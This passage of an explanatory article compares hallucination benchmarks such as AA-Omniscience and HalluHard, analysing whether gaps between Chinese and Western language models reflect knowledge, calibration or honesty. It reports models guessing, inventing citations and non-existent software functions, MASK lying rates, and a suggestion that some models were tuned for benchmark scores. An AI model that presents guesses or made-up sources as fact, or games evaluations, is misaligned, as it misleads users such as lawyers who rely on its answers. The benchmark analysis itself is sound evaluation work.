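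The hallucination rate here, unlike Vectara's, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 answered 25.1% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 28.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Of every 100 questions, it got about 25 right, got 21 wrong and declined 54, which gives it an index of 4.

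Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 looks much less cautious. On Artificial Analysis' September 2026 *AA-Omniscience* board, it had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, more than twice GLM-5.2's, although the two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers. The rates differ because Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly, which left far fewer on which it could abstain, presumably the hardest ones. When it answered, it was right about three-quarters of the time, compared with slightly more than half for GLM-5.2.

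A model's hallucination rate can even rise while its answers become more reliable. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a hallucination rate of 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6, but its accuracy had risen from 33% to 46%. Out of 100 questions, K3 gave about 28 wrong answers and K2.6 about 26, but K3 gave 13 more right ones.

The lowest hallucination rate on the September board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can know few of the answers, so it must have declined almost every question. Declining is admirable in a way, but it would be odd to call this the most honest model because of its score.

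#### How it compares with summary scores

In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) published index scores for several models that also appear in CodingFleet's May 2026 figures from Vectara's current board:

| Model | Hallucination rate, current board | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 26 |

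Of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro has the best summary score and the worst index score, while Claude Opus 4.7 has the worst summary score and the second-best index score. The summary scores are close together, and the two companies may have run the models at different reasoning settings, so the exact order doesn't mean much. But someone who chose DeepSeek V4 Pro for its summary score and then asked it questions without supplying documents would be using the weakest of the five for that task.

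Western models show the same split. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of only 1.4% on Vectara's original board, but Jackson and colleagues found that on Omniscience it guessed wrongly on 81% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 had a middling 4.2% on Vectara's board, but on Omniscience its rate was 48% and it had the highest index at launch.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version with 3,000 questions, whose scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, while Fable 5.1's, inferred from its scores, was about 69%. Two leading American models can therefore differ greatly in how readily they abstain.

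#### Calibration is only part of honesty

The index mostly measures knowledge, while the hallucination rate is closer to measuring *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also separates accuracy from avoiding hallucination, and gives accuracy twice the weight in the company's overall ranking of models.

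Calibration is related to honesty, but a badly calibrated model may believe its wrong answers. It would be dishonest only if it presented an answer as fact despite having little confidence in it. Omniscience can't detect this, because it records one answer per question and doesn't measure belief separately. Testers could borrow MASK's method and ask each question several times. A model that gave a different heating value for coal coke each time, without ever expressing doubt, would be bluffing, while one that repeated the same wrong value would more likely be mistaken.

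### HalluHard: citing sources from memory

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming. Another language model writes the two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

Outside programming, a judge model extracts individual claims from the answers, looks for each cited source, and reads its full text where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it:

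$$\text{HalluHard rate} = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims the judge could check}}$$

In one example, a model's answer correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between two human annotators.

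For programming, the judge instead fails a whole response if it uses a software package, function or option that doesn't exist. These are some of the rates that Fan and colleagues report without web search:

| Model | Average of four subjects | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking off | 71.8% | 50.3% |
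| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 75.8% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 77.1% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% |

The Chinese models did clearly worse than the leading American ones and about as well as the small American ones. Newer models haven't closed the gap. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 had a rate of 74.8% without web search, against 46.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Thinking. That 28-point gap is wider than the 23-point gap between GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2.

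HalluHard's order also differs from Vectara's. When Vectara's current board launched, DeepSeek-V3.2 was near the top, while Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. On HalluHard, Gemini 3 Pro did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 14 points.

HalluHard also measures knowledge and access to information more than honesty. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but there is no reason to think that looking up sources makes a model more honest. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if the main obstacle was how much a model remembers.

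A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about whether models admit ignorance. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper in training, enough to prompt an answer but not to get it right. This guessing looks more like poor judgment about half-remembered facts than a willingness to deceive.

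Thinking had opposite effects on two developers' models in this experiment. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially about obscure items, but DeepSeek's model did not. This is some evidence that OpenAI had trained its model to recognize the limits of its knowledge better than DeepSeek had.

### GLM-5.2 looks cautious on one test and careless on another

GLM-5.2 declined more than half of the questions on Omniscience, yet about three-quarters of its claims failed on HalluHard. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap probably also reflects the instructions. Artificial Analysis tells models to abstain unless they are confident. Fan and colleagues tell them to provide citations, which is hard to do accurately without a search tool. A model that tends to follow instructions may produce a plausible reference instead of saying that it can't recall one.

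If so, GLM-5.2 can often detect gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably report them unless prompted. A stricter standard of honesty would require it to report them unprompted. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a sentence to HalluHard's instructions, saying that omitting a citation is better than giving a doubtful one, and measuring how much each model's hallucination rate falls. A large drop for GLM-5.2 and a small one for GPT-5.4-Thinking would suggest that much of the gap between them comes from how they respond to the request for citations.

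### What this means for the gap between Chinese and Western models

True statements that R1 added to its summaries inflated its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, and a higher rate for that reason isn't evidence of dishonesty. MASK is a better measure of honesty, and R1 did better on it than V3 and about as well as GPT-4o. In HKU's scores, R1 was also far behind o3 on faithfulness but slightly ahead of it on factual questions.

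However, true additions can't explain the Chinese models' weaker results on the other tests. On Omniscience, a correct answer earns a point wherever the model got it from. On HalluHard, a true claim can fail if the cited source doesn't support it, but the model has then told the user something false about the source. In programming, where the gap is especially wide, a failure means the model used something that doesn't exist. True additions also can't explain V3's lying rate on MASK, which is the second highest of the ten.

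Most of the gap on Omniscience and HalluHard is more likely due to less knowledge than to less honesty. GLM-5.2 guessed relatively little, so its low index comes mainly from answering only a quarter of the questions correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to have a calibration problem in addition to knowing less. Artificial Analysis found that it hallucinated significantly more than other models with downloadable weights, most of which are also Chinese.

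The Decoder says the HalluHard results give reason to suspect that developers optimized the Chinese models for benchmark scores instead of real-world reliability. That is possible, but the results don't show it. All the Chinese models in the HalluHard comparison have downloadable weights and all the Western ones are proprietary, so the difference may have more to do with size, training budget or business model than with country. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a Western model with downloadable weights, would have been a useful addition. When Omniscience launched, Llama scored better on its index than the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less.

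These results matter most to people who use a model without giving it documents. A lawyer who asks a model to recall precedents from memory has good reason to prefer GPT-5.4-Thinking to GLM-5.2, but would still have to check every citation, since nearly half of GPT-5.4-Thinking's claims failed too.
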